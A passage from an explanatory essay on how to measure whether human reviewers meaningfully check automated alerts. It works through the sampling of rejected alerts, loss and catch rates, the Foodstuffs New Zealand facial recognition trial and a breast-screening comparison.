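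*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* recommends similar measures, including how often reviewers accept errors, change correct answers or disagree. Ghanem adds the share of planted errors that reviewers catch over time. Ghanem also says that an operator who never overrides an imperfect machine isn't reviewing. Like the Information Commissioner's warning about routine agreement, that test is hard to apply to a system that is wrong once in 200 alerts.

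Operators should also follow up a random sample of rejected alerts. Suppose reviewers accept 600 of 1,000 alerts, and officers find that 500 were correct and 100 false. An independent examiner with more time then checks 100 of the 400 rejected alerts and finds that ten were correct. That suggests reviewers rejected about 40 correct alerts in total.

$$L \approx \frac{40}{500+40} = 7.4\% \qquad C \approx \frac{360}{100+360} = 78\%$$

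Without the sample, the operator would have counted all 400 rejections as correct and reported a loss rate of zero. The examiner can also make mistakes, and should not know how the reviewer decided. London's police reject so few alerts that an examiner could check every rejection.

No police force or maker of AI agents appears to publish all of these figures. The New Zealand trial came closer than most by reporting both alerts and confirmed matches. If all 534 unconfirmed alerts were false, its records allow a rough estimate of the catch rate, but the range is wide because the notes were poor. Sagen's critical article for a civil liberties group, *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, quotes the inquiry's estimate of up to 13 failures of the checking process. Sagen adds 104 cases in which staff notes left it unclear whether the match was right or whether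 anyone had approached the person.

Staff caught about 98% of false alerts if the 13 were the only ones that got through, and 78% if all 117 were false alerts that got through. Both figures are uncertain because some of the failures may have involved correct matches that only one person had checked. The loss rate is unknown because nobody reported checking whether rejected matches were correct.

Breast screening is a better model because Taylor-Phillips and colleagues could study the time spent on each case, the experts' decisions and what later happened to the women. Screening found cancer in 8,761 women, and another 2,046 developed symptoms and were diagnosed within three years. So screening found about 81% of the known cancers. It perhaps found a larger share of those visible at the time, since some of the others may have developed later.

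Police can't follow passers-by for three years, and keeping their photographs for an audit would create a new privacy risk. Foodstuffs North Island deletes the images from each alert at midnight but keeps a written record for three years. An operator with the same rule could have someone re-examine a sample of the images before midnight and keep only the result.
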